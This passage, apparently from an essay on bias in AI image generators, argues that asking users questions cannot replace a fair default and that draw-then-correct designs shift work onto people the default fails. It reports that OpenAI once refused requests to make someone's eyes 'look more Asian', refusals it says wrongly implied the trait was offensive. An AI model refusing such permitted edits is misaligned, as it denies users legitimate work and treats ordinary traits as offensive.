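Asking questions also can't replace a default for users who don't care. If everyone who asked for a doctor were happy with a man, the generator would never ask a question under the formula, and it could draw only men. The pictures people see online would still be badly skewed, so what individual users want can't be the only standard.

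The usual alternative is to draw first and let the user ask for changes, as Google recommended when it brought back pictures of people. This works only if companies allow those changes. OpenAI used to block requests such as making someone's eyes "look more Asian". The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* explains that these refusals wrongly implied the trait was offensive. This approach also leaves the extra work to the people the default doesn't fit, and the correction may fail where the default is strong, as it often did with Qwen-Image.
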